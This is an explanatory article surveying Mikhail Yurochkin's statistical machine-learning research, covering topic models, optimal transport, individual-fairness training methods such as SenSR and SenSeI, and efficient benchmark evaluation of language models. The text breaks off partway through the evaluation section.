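# Mikhail Yurochkin on weak-to-strong generalization, fairness and efficient evaluation of language models

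## Yurochkin's career and the statistical ideas behind his work

Mikhail Yurochkin is a statistician and machine-learning researcher. Nearly all his work is joint, and most of it treats problems in artificial intelligence as problems of statistical estimation. He worked with Yuekai Sun of the University of Michigan to develop SenSR and SenSeI, two methods for training models to treat comparable people alike. He also worked with Felipe Maia Polo and others on testing language models with fewer questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated a model's score on a test of 14,000 questions from only 100 of them. A more recent group of papers, led by Seamus Somerstep, concerns weak-to-strong generalization, the use of a less capable model's outputs to train a more capable one without losing the stronger model's abilities.

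### Career and public statements

Yurochkin earned his PhD in statistics at Michigan under XuanLong Nguyen, with a 2018 thesis on geometric inference in topic models. He then joined IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where he became a research manager and led the Statistical Large Language Modeling group. By August 2025 he had moved to the foundation-model institute (IFM) of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. On his home page he describes himself as a Staff AI Scientist at the institute's Silicon Valley lab, where he leads data mixing for pre-training, which means deciding what share of a language model's training text should come from each kind of source. The bibliography page *Mikhail Yurochkin* lists at least 84 papers between 2016 and 2025. They include one on K2-Think, a reasoning system from September 2025, though the author list does not show what he contributed.

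Yurochkin's public remarks are mostly about cost and measurement. In *1000s of Customized LLMs*, an MIT-IBM lab talk, he assumed that today's AI is capable and said that evaluation and efficiency are what is missing. In *An air traffic controller for LLMs*, an IBM Research article about sending each query to the model that offers the best value, he recalled when ChatGPT was the only good option and said that now "we have the opportunity to consider price, performance, and other goals". The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, summarizing a 2025 IBM Research profile of him, credited him with work to make AI more inclusive, accessible and relevant to everyday life. None of these statements deals with AI risk or governance. He appears to have published little on either outside his papers, so his views on aligning very capable models have to come from the papers, where he shares them with his co-authors.

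### Topics as corners, documents as points

Yurochkin's thesis was on topic models, which summarise a large collection of texts by finding its themes. In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary and a document is a set of weights on the topics. To generate each word, the model draws a topic according to the document's weights, then draws a word from that topic. The topic that produced each word is a latent concept, meaning an unobserved variable that determines which component of a mixture produced an output.

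Take a vocabulary of three words (*ship*, *gun*, *species*) and three topics:

| Topic | ship | gun | species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| War | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Biology | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A document that is 50% sailing, 30% war and 20% biology uses *ship* with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.31 for *gun* and 0.24 for *species*. If each topic is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its three word probabilities, the topics form the corners of a triangle. The document, at (0.45, 0.31, 0.24), lies inside the triangle because it is a weighted average of the corners. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the topics. If the corners are known, one can also calculate the weights from the document's word probabilities. For example, the probability of *ship* is 0.1 + 0.7 × (weight on sailing), so 0.45 implies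 a sailing weight of 0.5.

In practice the corners are what one wants to find. All one has is a cloud of documents, each a little off its true position because a finite text is a noisy sample of its own word probabilities. The usual methods estimate a topic label for every word, and those labels are partly redundant: swap the names "topic 1" and "topic 2" throughout and the likelihood stays the same. Yurochkin and Nguyen (2016), in *Geometric Dirichlet Means algorithm for topic inference*, summed the labels out and worked with the shape that remained. They bounded the likelihood above and below by expressions in the squared distance between observed and predicted word frequencies. That justified a simpler goal, which is to find the polytope $B$ (the many-cornered version of the triangle) that minimises

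$$G(B)=\sum_m N_m \min_{x\in B}\lVert x-\bar w_m\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar w_m$ holds the word frequencies of document $m$ and $N_m$ is its length. Long documents count for more because their frequencies are less noisy.

Their algorithm approximates this minimum geometrically. It computes the centre of all the documents and sorts them into as many clusters as there are topics. The middle of each cluster lies towards a corner but falls short of it, because it averages documents that also contain other topics. The algorithm therefore draws a ray from the overall centre through the cluster's middle and extends it until it is as far from the centre as the cluster's farthest document. In the toy example, if the overall centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the middle of the sailing cluster is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the farthest document is 1.75 times as far from the centre as that middle, the ray ends at (0.8,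 0.1, 0.1), which is the sailing topic. If extending a ray makes a word's probability negative, the algorithm sets that probability to zero and rescales the rest.

Yurochkin and Nguyen proved that the estimates converge to the true corners as documents accumulate, but under strong assumptions: all topics are equally far apart, document weights follow a symmetric distribution, and each document's underlying word probabilities are observed. A second result drops the equal spacing but requires each document to be almost entirely about one topic. Real collections satisfy neither the equal-spacing nor the single-topic condition exactly. In simulations with data generated from the topic model, a version with tuned ray lengths matched the accuracy of Gibbs sampling, the slow but accurate standard method, and the untuned version was among the fastest methods tested. Short documents did little harm,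 probably because the cluster averages smooth out their noise.

The same picture returns in the later work on language models. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, model a language model's answer $y$ to a query $x$ as a mixture over latent concepts $k$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k).$$

Aligning the model changes the weights $p(k\mid x)$ but not the components. Data mixing has the same form, with known data sources as the components and weights chosen by the engineer. In *One-shot/static data mixing*, a page of University of Michigan course notes, the task is to choose weights for several sources so that a model trained on the blend does well on a set of measures.

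In an early paper separate from his geometric work, Yurochkin, Nguyen and Nikolaos Vasiloglou used factorization machines to estimate how several variables jointly affect an outcome (2017). Factorization machines describe each variable by a short list of numbers, which avoids fitting a separate coefficient for every combination of variables.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport compares two distributions by the cheapest plan for moving the mass of one onto the other. Suppose there are seven shovelfuls of sand at the start of a path and three at the 4-metre mark, and the sand has to end up as four at 1 metre and six at 5 metres. One plan takes four shovelfuls from the start to the 1-metre mark, the other three from the start all the way to 5 metres, and the far three one metre along. It costs 4 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 22 shovel-metres. A worse plan brings the far three back to the 1-metre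 mark, tops that pile up with one from the start, and hauls the remaining six to 5 metres, for a cost of 9 + 1 + 30 = 40. No plan beats 22. Divided by the ten shovelfuls, that gives a distance of 2.2, which is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements. In general, with $C_{ij}$ the cost of moving a unit from place $i$ to place $j$ and $\Gamma_{ij}$ the amount moved,

$$W_1=\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\Gamma_{ij},$$

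subject to every pile in the first arrangement being emptied and every pile in the second filled.

Texts fit this scheme once words have positions, which word embeddings provide by turning each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. In 2015 Matt Kusner and colleagues defined the word mover's distance between two documents as the least total distance needed to move the words of one onto the words of the other. It works well but is very slow for long texts, because the computing time grows a little faster than the cube of the number of distinct words.

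Yurochkin, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Document Representation*, used transport twice to get around this. They fitted a topic model with 70 topics, kept the 20 heaviest words of each, and computed the word mover's distance between every pair of topics once for the whole collection. They then compared documents by moving weight between topics instead of words, multiplying each amount moved by the stored distance and finding the plan with the smallest total. The document above has weights of 0.5 on sailing, 0.3 on war and 0.2 on biology, and a second might have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If sailing and biology are 2 units apart and going through war is no shorter, the best plan moves 0.3 of the weight from sailing to biology, so the documents are 0.6 apart. The result is a true distance when the topics are all different and each document corresponds to only one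 set of weights, which is again the geometry of points in a polytope.

The hierarchical method saves the most time on books. In the Project Gutenberg collection the team used, a book has on average 4,367 distinct words but only about 13 topics that matter. On one desktop processor, the method compared 1,720 pairs of books a second, while the word mover's distance compared 0.3. At those rates, comparing all 4.6 million pairs among the 3,037 books would take about 45 minutes with the hierarchical method and roughly half a year with the word mover's distance. MIT News reported in *Finding a good read among billions of choices* that the method is more than 800 times faster than the next best. That is true if the next best is a relaxed form of the word mover's distance, which handled two pairs a second. But the team also timed a cruder shortcut that keeps only each document's 20 most frequent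 words and compared 359 pairs a second. The hierarchical method was about five times faster than this shortcut and more accurate. On tweets, which have about ten distinct words each, it was slower than the plain word mover's distance.

The team tested accuracy with nearest-neighbour classification of documents from eight collections. The hierarchical distance did best on average, with its clearest gains on long texts, but no method was best on every collection. Plain word-frequency weighting did strikingly well on medical abstracts and newsgroup posts. Over six collections, the hierarchical distance had an average correlation of 0.60 with the word mover's distance, compared with 0.89 for the relaxed version, so it is better understood as a separate distance than as a fast approximation.

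A person can read the plan because it moves topics. The team's example compares Frank Stockton's novel *The Great War Syndicate* with a lecture by the biologist Thomas Huxley. The plan sends Huxley's geography topic to Stockton's sailing topic, and both are full of words like *sea*, *water* and *island*. It sends Huxley's knowledge topic to Stockton's war topic, which seems to reflect leftover weight more than a shared theme, since a transport plan has to send all the weight somewhere. Yurochkin told MIT News that people asked to compare two books break each into simple concepts and compare those. In *Topics are more meaningful than words. AI for comparative literature*, Yurochkin, Claici and colleagues (2019) summarized the paper as "Topics more meaningful than words."

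Yurochkin used optimal transport in much of his later work, including the fairness methods. Two smaller papers also use it. Multilevel Wasserstein clustering, by Nhat Ho and colleagues (2017), clusters individual data points and whole groups of points at the same time. In k-mixup, Kristjan Greenewald and colleagues (2023) create extra training examples by matching small batches of data through optimal transport and blending the matched points.

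### Reweighting old data for a new task

A model is often used on data that differs from its training data. Statisticians call the training data the source, the new data the target, and the difference between them distribution shift. Somerstep and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift. Under covariate shift the inputs change, under label shift the frequencies of the answers change, and under posterior drift the right answer to the same input changes. The problem they study is posterior drift, because new weights on the latent concepts change how the model should answer the same query.

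Often the target has no labels at all, and one would still like to know how well the model will do on it. Subha Maity, Yurochkin, Moulinath Banerjee and Sun took up this problem in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2023). They assume that the target density $q$ equals the source density $p$ times an exponential weight:

$$q(x,y)=p(x,y)\,\exp\{\alpha_y+\theta_y^{\top}T(x)\},$$

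where $T(x)$ is a list of features of the input and the numbers $\alpha_y$ and $\theta_y$ may differ from label to label. If they are the same for every label, only the inputs shift. If every $\theta_y$ is zero, only the label frequencies do. Other choices let the relation between input and label move as well.

Suppose a classifier is trained on labelled photographs, 80% taken by day and 20% at night, and is right on 95% of the day photographs and 60% of the night ones. Its accuracy on this source data is 88%. The new, unlabelled photographs are 40% day and 60% night. To match this mix, each labelled day photograph gets a weight of 0.5 and each night photograph a weight of 3. With $T(x)$ equal to 0 by day and 1 by night, these weights correspond to $\alpha=\ln 0.5$ and $\theta=\ln 6$. The reweighted accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, which estimates accuracy on the new photographs without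 requiring labels for them. The same weights can be used to retrain the classifier for the new conditions.

In this example, one could find the weights by counting. With many features and label-dependent tilts, one has to estimate them by choosing the $\alpha_y$ and $\theta_y$ that make the reweighted source inputs as similar as possible to the target inputs. This can fail in ways the unlabelled data may not reveal. Reweighting cannot make up for cases missing from the source, so no weights help if the source has no night photographs. Two different tilts might also produce the same inputs with different labels, and the data then cannot show which tilt is right. And if night photographs are harder in the new setting than in the old one, for a reason $T(x)$ does not capture, the 74% will be too high.

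Lilian Ngweta, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) separated style from content in the features of an already trained image model, so that a classifier can rely on the content when the style changes. Predictor-corrector methods for gradual shift, which forecast how the best model will change and then correct the forecast with new data, are related but do not appear among Yurochkin's listed papers.

### Merging networks and compressing adapters

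In federated learning, several parties, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Averaging their networks' weights by position can mix unrelated neurons, because the order of neurons within a network is arbitrary. Neuron 3 at one hospital may do the job of neuron 17 at another. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019), by Yurochkin, Mayank Agarwal and colleagues, treats each local neuron as a noisy copy of an unseen global one. The method assigns each local neuron to the global neuron it fits best, creates a new global neuron when none fits, and averages only the matched neurons. It is "nonparametric" because the number of global neurons is inferred from the data. Matching all the layers of a deep network at once works poorly, so the successor method FedMA, by Hongyi Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), matches and averages one layer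 at a time. It then freezes that layer and has the parties retrain the layers above before it matches the next one.

Yurochkin's later work includes research on adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) customises a language model by freezing its weights and adding the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024), Jiacheng Zhu and colleagues found that $A$ extracts features from the input and $B$ uses them to produce the output. They also found that a random, untrained $A$ works nearly as well as a trained one, so one can train only $B$, with about half as many trainable parameters.

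Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, describe production systems in which hundreds of adapters share one base model. Although each adapter is small, Yurochkin estimates that a thousand take up about ten times as much space as the model itself, too much for a graphics processor's memory. *Compress then Serve* (2025), which Yurochkin co-wrote, replaces each product $B_iA_i$ with $U\Sigma_iV^{\top}$, where all adapters share $U$ and $V$ and each keeps only its own small matrix $\Sigma_i$. With a shared basis of 64 columns, an adapter of the size above shrinks from 131,000 numbers to 4,096.

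In his talk, Yurochkin reported that adapters kept their performance even with a reconstruction error of up to 50%. A single shared basis saved more than 80% of the space for up to 100 adapters, but less for 500, because they have too little in common. Sorting the adapters into clusters, each with its own basis, raised the saving above 95% for both 500 and 1,000 adapters. He also suggested that large collections of adapters could serve as specialised checkers that switch on in the middle of an answer. One of them could attach a confidence estimate to what the model has just written.

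## Individual fairness: training models to treat comparable people alike

In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. In *SENSEI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) use this audit as a pattern for testing a model. They change something about a person that should not matter and check whether the output changes.

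Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had put the underlying idea into a formula in 2011. A model $h$ is individually fair if, for every pair of people $x$ and $x'$,

$$d_y(h(x),h(x'))\le L\,d_x(x,x').$$

Here $d_y$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The fair metric, $d_x$, is a distance between inputs that is small when two people deserve the same treatment, even if they differ in a sensitive attribute. Two résumés that differ only in the name have a fair distance of zero, so their scores must match. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and $L$ is 2, their scores may differ by at most 0.2.

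Group fairness instead compares averages across groups, for example by requiring similar loan approval rates for applicants of different ethnicities. A bank could meet that condition and still approve one applicant while rejecting another whose file differs only in the name.

### SenSR: training against an auditor

Dwork's condition covers every possible pair of people, so a finite sample cannot establish it. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, showed that the exact condition does not carry over from a training set to the population, but a version allowing a small share of violations does. SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness) relaxes the condition differently, by working with averages.

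Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, start from a set of sensitive directions, along which inputs vary with gender or race, for instance. Their fair metric is

$$d_x(x_1,x_2)^2=(x_1-x_2)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x_1-x_2),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ removes the sensitive directions, so that movement along them adds nothing to the distance.

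An imagined auditor then moves the training points around to raise the model's loss. Each move costs the squared fair distance, the average cost may not exceed a budget $\epsilon$, and the labels stay fixed. This is optimal transport with free travel in the sensitive directions. The model's parameters $\theta$ have to do well on whatever data the auditor produces:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z,\theta)],$$

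where $P_n$ is the training data, $W(P,P_n)$ is the cost of turning it into $P$, and $\ell$ is the loss on an example $Z=(x,y)$.

Nobody can search through all distributions $P$ directly. A duality result gets around this by turning the budget into a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\max_x\big[\ell((x,y_i),\theta)-\lambda\,d_x^2(x,x_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

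The auditor can now treat each person separately, moving $x_i$ to the $x$ that maximizes the expression in square brackets. This rule is called the "unfair map" because it shows where the model does badly on comparable people. Each training iteration moves a small batch of points by the unfair map, raises $\lambda$ if the moves went over budget (or lowers it if they stayed under), and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the moved points.

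In a two-dimensional example, let the horizontal coordinate $u$ reflect group membership and run from −2 to 2, and let the vertical coordinate $v$ reflect qualifications. Only vertical movement is penalized. A logistic model computes the log-odds of a positive label as $2v+u$. A person at $u=1$, $v=1$ whose correct label is positive has log-odds of 3 and a loss of 0.05. The auditor can move this person to $u=-2$ without penalty, which lowers the log-odds to 0 and raises the loss to 0.69. With a penalty of $\lambda=10$, the best additional vertical move is only 0.05 and raises the loss to 0.75.

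A model that ignores $u$ and computes $2v$ has a loss of 0.13 on the same person, worse than the first model's 0.05. But moving the person sideways doesn't change its output, so the auditor can barely raise the loss. Ordinary training on this person therefore favours the first model, while SenSR favours the second. In the version that Yurochkin and colleagues plot, a small minority group lies to the right of a large majority. Ordinary logistic regression mostly fits the majority and does badly on the minority, while SenSR learns a boundary that treats the two groups alike.

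Unlike Dwork's condition, SenSR compares the output at the moved point with the person's correct label rather than with the person's original output, so it requires accuracy as well as equal treatment. Because the budget is an average, the audit finds violations in aggregate and gives no guarantee for any one person.

### What the guarantee needs

Yurochkin and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot do much damage to a model trained this way, even on the whole population. The proof assumes bounded inputs and a bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with fair distance. It also needs the candidate models to include one whose worst-case loss is at most some small $\delta^*$, since no training method can find a fair and accurate model that does not exist. The gap between the trained model's worst-case and ordinary loss is then at most $\delta^*+2\delta_n$, where, with probability at least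 $1-t$,

$$\delta_n\le\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big[48\Big(\mathfrak C+\frac{LD^2}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big)+M\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(2/t)}\Big]+\delta_c\,\frac{LD^2}{\sqrt\epsilon} .$$

In this bound, $\mathfrak C$ measures how complex the set of candidate models is, $D$ is the diameter of the input space, $M$ is the largest possible loss, $L$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $\delta_c$ is the error in the metric. With 100 times as much training data, every term shrinks to a tenth except the one with $\delta_c$, which does not contain $n$. That term shrinks only if the learned metric gets closer to the correct one.

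The method's certificate also depends on the metric. A practitioner can compute the gap on the training data and use it as evidence that the model is fair, but a model that passes this check with the wrong metric may fail it with the right one.

### SenSR's results

In one test, a small neural network classified words as positive or negative from their embeddings. Names should carry no sentiment, but the baseline scored names typical of white Americans as much more positive than names typical of African Americans, with an average gap of 7.01 in log-odds. Yurochkin and colleagues extracted 50 sensitive directions from a list of about 11,000 New York baby names, which included only 32 of the 94 names in the test. SenSR cut the race gap to 0.30 and the gender gap from 5.59 to 0.19, while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. Deleting the sensitive directions from the data before ordinary training left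 a race gap of 1.00 and a gender gap of 1.99. An earlier method for debiasing word embeddings reduced the race gap only to 6.85.

They also tried building the metric from the 94 test names. This reduced the race gap further, to 0.11, but the metric overfit to those names and worked less well on a pair of sentences about going out for Italian or Mexican food. The sentiment gap between those sentences was 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the baby-name metric and 4.10 for the baseline.

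The other test used the Adult dataset, which contains census records of about 45,000 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. SenSR improved consistency a good deal but lowered accuracy by four percentage points. The table below shows the figures for SenSR and SenSeI.

### SenSeI: penalising differences in output

SenSeI (sensitive set invariance) gives the auditor another goal, which is to find comparable inputs whose outputs differ as much as possible. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

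$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,h(X))]+\rho R(h),\qquad R(h)=\max_\Pi\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi[d_y(h(X),h(X'))].$$

Here $\Pi$ pairs each person $X$ with a hypothetical counterpart $X'$, and the average fair distance within pairs may not exceed $\epsilon$. The correct label $Y$ appears only in the loss. Suppose a model gives a qualified applicant log-odds of 12 and a comparable applicant log-odds of 6. Both losses are below 0.003, so SenSR does little to correct the gap, while SenSeI penalises the difference of 6. However, a model that gives everyone the same output has a penalty of zero, even if its predictions are useless. The number $\rho$ sets how much accuracy to give up for consistency, which users cannot control as directly in SenSR.

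$R(h)$ is an average, but it limits how many people the model can treat very differently from someone comparable. If $R(h)$ is at most 0.02, then at most 20% of people have a counterpart within distance $\epsilon$ whose output differs from theirs by 0.1 or more.

| Method on Adult | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Largest gender gap | Largest race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
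| Baseline network | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.216 | 0.105 |
| Deleting sensitive directions | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.086 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.110 | 0.078 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| SenSeI ($\rho=40$) | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.053 | 0.064 |

Balanced accuracy weights high and low earners equally. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" becomes "wife" or the reverse. The gaps are differences between groups in how often the model classifies people correctly. Adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method, narrows the gaps but is less consistent for individuals than the baseline. Deleting the sensitive directions guarantees perfect consistency for gender and race but hardly helps with "husband" and "wife", which also indicate gender.

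Yurochkin and Sun also trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, using features from the language model BERT. They counted a prediction as consistent if it stayed the same whichever of 50 identity words, such as "gay" and "muslim", the comment contained. Consistency rose from 0.621 for the baseline to 0.773 for SenSeI, 0.729 for SenSR and 0.763 for counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises differences between a comment and a copy with a randomly swapped identity word. The reported spreads over ten runs were 0.04 to 0.05, so the order of the three fair methods is uncertain. With SenSeI, balanced accuracy fell from 0.807 to 0.791, and the prediction still changed with the identity word for nearly a quarter of comments.

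A third task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography. SenSeI raised consistency under swapped gender pronouns from 0.942 to 0.977, while balanced accuracy stayed level (0.842 and 0.843). Gender may have been a misleading cue in this task, in which case ignoring it would not reduce accuracy.

### Who chooses the metric?

All of this requires a fair metric. Dwork and colleagues left the choice to regulators or civil rights organisations, but few have supplied one. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi say in *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) that strong assumptions, including that society can agree on a metric, stand in the way of deployment. People's judgments may not even fit a metric, because they may violate the triangle inequality, as *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) points out. For example, someone might find Ann fully comparable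 to Bea, and Bea to Cat, but not Ann to Cat.

Will Fleisher argued in *What's Fair About Individual Fairness?* (2021) that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness, because similar treatment does not guarantee fair treatment. Even a lender that rejects everyone treats comparable people alike. Fleisher added that metrics learned from people may reproduce their biases, that someone has to make moral judgments before a metric can exist, and that for many tasks the relevant values have no common scale. Reuben Binns argued in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that the two kinds of fairness seem to conflict mainly when people apply the measures without asking what causes the unfairness in a given setting. Someone designing a metric for university admissions, for example, has to decide whether a low test score reflects a weak applicant or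 a poor school.

In reply, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from the premise that people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and propose to encode only what they agree on. Their first method, FACE, takes groups of comparable examples, such as a list of first names, finds the directions in which the members of each group vary most, and removes those directions from the metric. The second, EXPLORE, takes pairs that people have labelled comparable or not. It assumes that a person calls a pair comparable with probability $2/(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is the squared fair distance, and picks the metric that best fits the labels. The probability is 1 at distance zero and 0.54 at $d=1$.

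FACE works well only if the members of each group differ in little besides sensitive attributes. If they also differ in relevant ways, part of the error remains however many examples there are. The bound on that part is $1/(r-1)$, where $r$ is the ratio of sensitive variation to all other variation. The bound is 0.1 when $r$ is 11, but at $r=2$ it is 1, which is uninformative because two such metrics can never differ by more than 1. This remaining error is one source of the $\delta_c$ in SenSR's guarantee.

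When names were treated as comparable, each of the two methods made five of seven unwanted associations in word embeddings statistically insignificant, including two or all three of the racial ones, depending on the method. Both kept harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, but neither removed the link between male terms and mathematics. On the Adult dataset, SenSR with an EXPLORE metric slightly beat plain SenSR on accuracy and on every fairness measure in the table. But Mukherjee and colleagues had labelled a man and a woman comparable if they were in the same income bracket, and any two people in different brackets incomparable. If an employer underpays a woman enough to put her in a lower bracket than a man who does the same job, this rule labels them incomparable, and the metric then reflects the discrimination.

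Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, studied learning a metric from people's ratings of individual criminal defendants, partly because records of past judgments are easier to get than fresh comparisons. But past judgments are likely to contain the biases that worry Fleisher. Learning a metric addresses the practical objection that none is available, and it works best where the comparison is uncontroversial, as with names. People still have to make the moral choice, which they now do when they select the examples.

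### Auditing, boosting and post-processing

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, turned the auditor into a hypothesis test. They shift each person's data a fixed number of steps in the direction that raises the loss, then average the ratio of the new loss to the old. They call the model unfair if the lower confidence limit exceeds 1.25, a threshold adapted from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. With an average ratio of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, a model would fail if tested on 400 people (lower limit 1.34) but not on 100 (1.17). On Adult, the test statistic was 3.68 for an ordinary network, 1.02 for SenSR and 5.71 for a group-fairness method. The group-fairness method had closed the gender gap but made individual treatment worse. The test needs access to the model's gradients, so it suits internal auditors best, and it can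 miss unfairness if the search stops too early.

Decision trees have no useful gradients, so SenSR cannot train them. Vargo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, solved this by restricting the auditor's search to inputs that already occur in the training data, which reduces it to a linear program. On German credit records, consistency under changes to marital status and gender rose from 0.920 to 0.974, while balanced accuracy fell from 0.723 to 0.715. Because of the restriction, the auditor cannot find unfairness where there is no training data.

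Sometimes a company has only a finished model's outputs. Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, link similar people in a graph and choose new scores $f$ that stay close to the old scores $\hat y$ but vary little along the links:

$$\min_f\ \sum_i(f_i-\hat y_i)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i\ne j}W_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2 .$$

If two linked people have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and both $\lambda$ and the link weight $W_{ij}$ are 1, the new scores are 0.7 and 0.5. On toxic comments, one version of the method raised consistency from 0.614 to 0.844 and lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.809 to 0.803. This is a better result than SenSeI's, but the method needs the unlabelled test data as a group. *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (2024), a follow-up, applies the same penalty during training, with a graph built from source and target data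 together.

### Under-represented groups and language models

Enforcing fairness can lower a model's performance on the target data when the mix of groups changes between training and use. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2021), by Maity, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and Sun, describes such cases and derives the conditions under which enforcing fairness leads to the best possible target model.

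Harm to small groups can start before anyone trains a classifier. In contrastive learning, a model learns to place related examples close together without using labels. Maity and colleagues found in 2024 that this training tends to merge the representations of under-represented groups with those of certain larger groups. They also found that the merging explains part of the errors that later classifiers make on the smaller groups.

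Ioana Baldini and colleagues, including Yurochkin, compared more than a dozen pretrained language models as toxicity classifiers in *Your fairness may vary* (2022). Changing the random starting point or the amount of training data could affect fairness even more than accuracy, and model size explained little of the variation. A developer who picks a model by accuracy alone therefore learns little about its fairness.

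Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks applied the résumé audit to language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), asking commercial and open models to screen candidates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests, but they failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. The racial gap was the reverse of the one Bertrand and Mullainathan had found among employers. Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences to below 2.5% by finding directions for race and gender in the models' internal activations and neutralising them. This approach resembles using a fair metric that ignores sensitive directions.

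## Estimating a language model's abilities from a small number of tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare language models, and a large one is expensive to run. In the tinyBenchmarks paper, Maia Polo and colleagues cite a figure of over 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in fees, for testing one model on HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford. Developers also repeat such tests many times, on successive versions of a model in training and with different wordings of the instructions.

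The obvious way to test a model with fewer questions is to ask a random sample of them. If a model would get 70% of the full set right, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. The sample score then differs from the full score by about 3.7 points on average, and by more than 9 points about one time in twenty. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

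tinyBenchmarks does better by using old results. Hundreds of models have already answered every question on the popular benchmarks, and public leaderboards record which answers were right. These records show which questions are hard, and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together.

### Choosing the questions

The simplest improvement on choosing questions at random is stratified sampling, which takes equal numbers of questions from each subject. A sample of 100 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, would include one or two questions per subject.

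One can also cluster questions by which earlier models answered them correctly. Each question gets a list with a one for every model that got it right and a zero for every model that got it wrong, and questions with similar lists form a cluster. The question nearest the middle of each cluster is its anchor point and represents the whole cluster. Its weight is the cluster's share of the benchmark. If three anchor points have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, a new model that misses only the second gets an estimated score of 70%.

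This relies on new models failing on the same groups of questions as old ones. The estimates got worse when Maia Polo and colleagues tried them on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance. Their preferred method therefore clusters questions by what they demand, using item response theory (IRT), a model from educational testing that predicts whether a test-taker answers a question correctly from the taker's abilities and the question's parameters. The probability that model $l$ gets question $i$ right is

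$$p_{il}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\theta_l+\beta_i)},$$

where $\theta_l$ lists the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ says how much the question draws on each of them, and a higher $\beta_i$ makes the question harder. Take a model with an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in law. It has a 73% chance on a question with $\beta=1$ that draws only on mathematics, with a coefficient of 1, and a 27% chance on an equally hard law question. In practice the abilities have no names. The team fitted models with 2, 5, 10 and 15 of them and kept whichever number best predicted answers it had held back.

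Clustering on $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ represents each question with at most 16 numbers, instead of one for every earlier model. Estimates from the resulting anchor points were only slightly less accurate for the specialised models.

### Filling in the questions nobody asked

The fitted model can also guess the answers to the remaining questions. One keeps the question parameters fixed, finds the abilities that make the new model's 100 answers most likely, and computes its chance on every other question. The p-IRT estimate ("performance IRT") of the full score is

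$$\hat Z_{\text{p-IRT}}=\hat\lambda\,\bar Y+(1-\hat\lambda)\,\bar p ,$$

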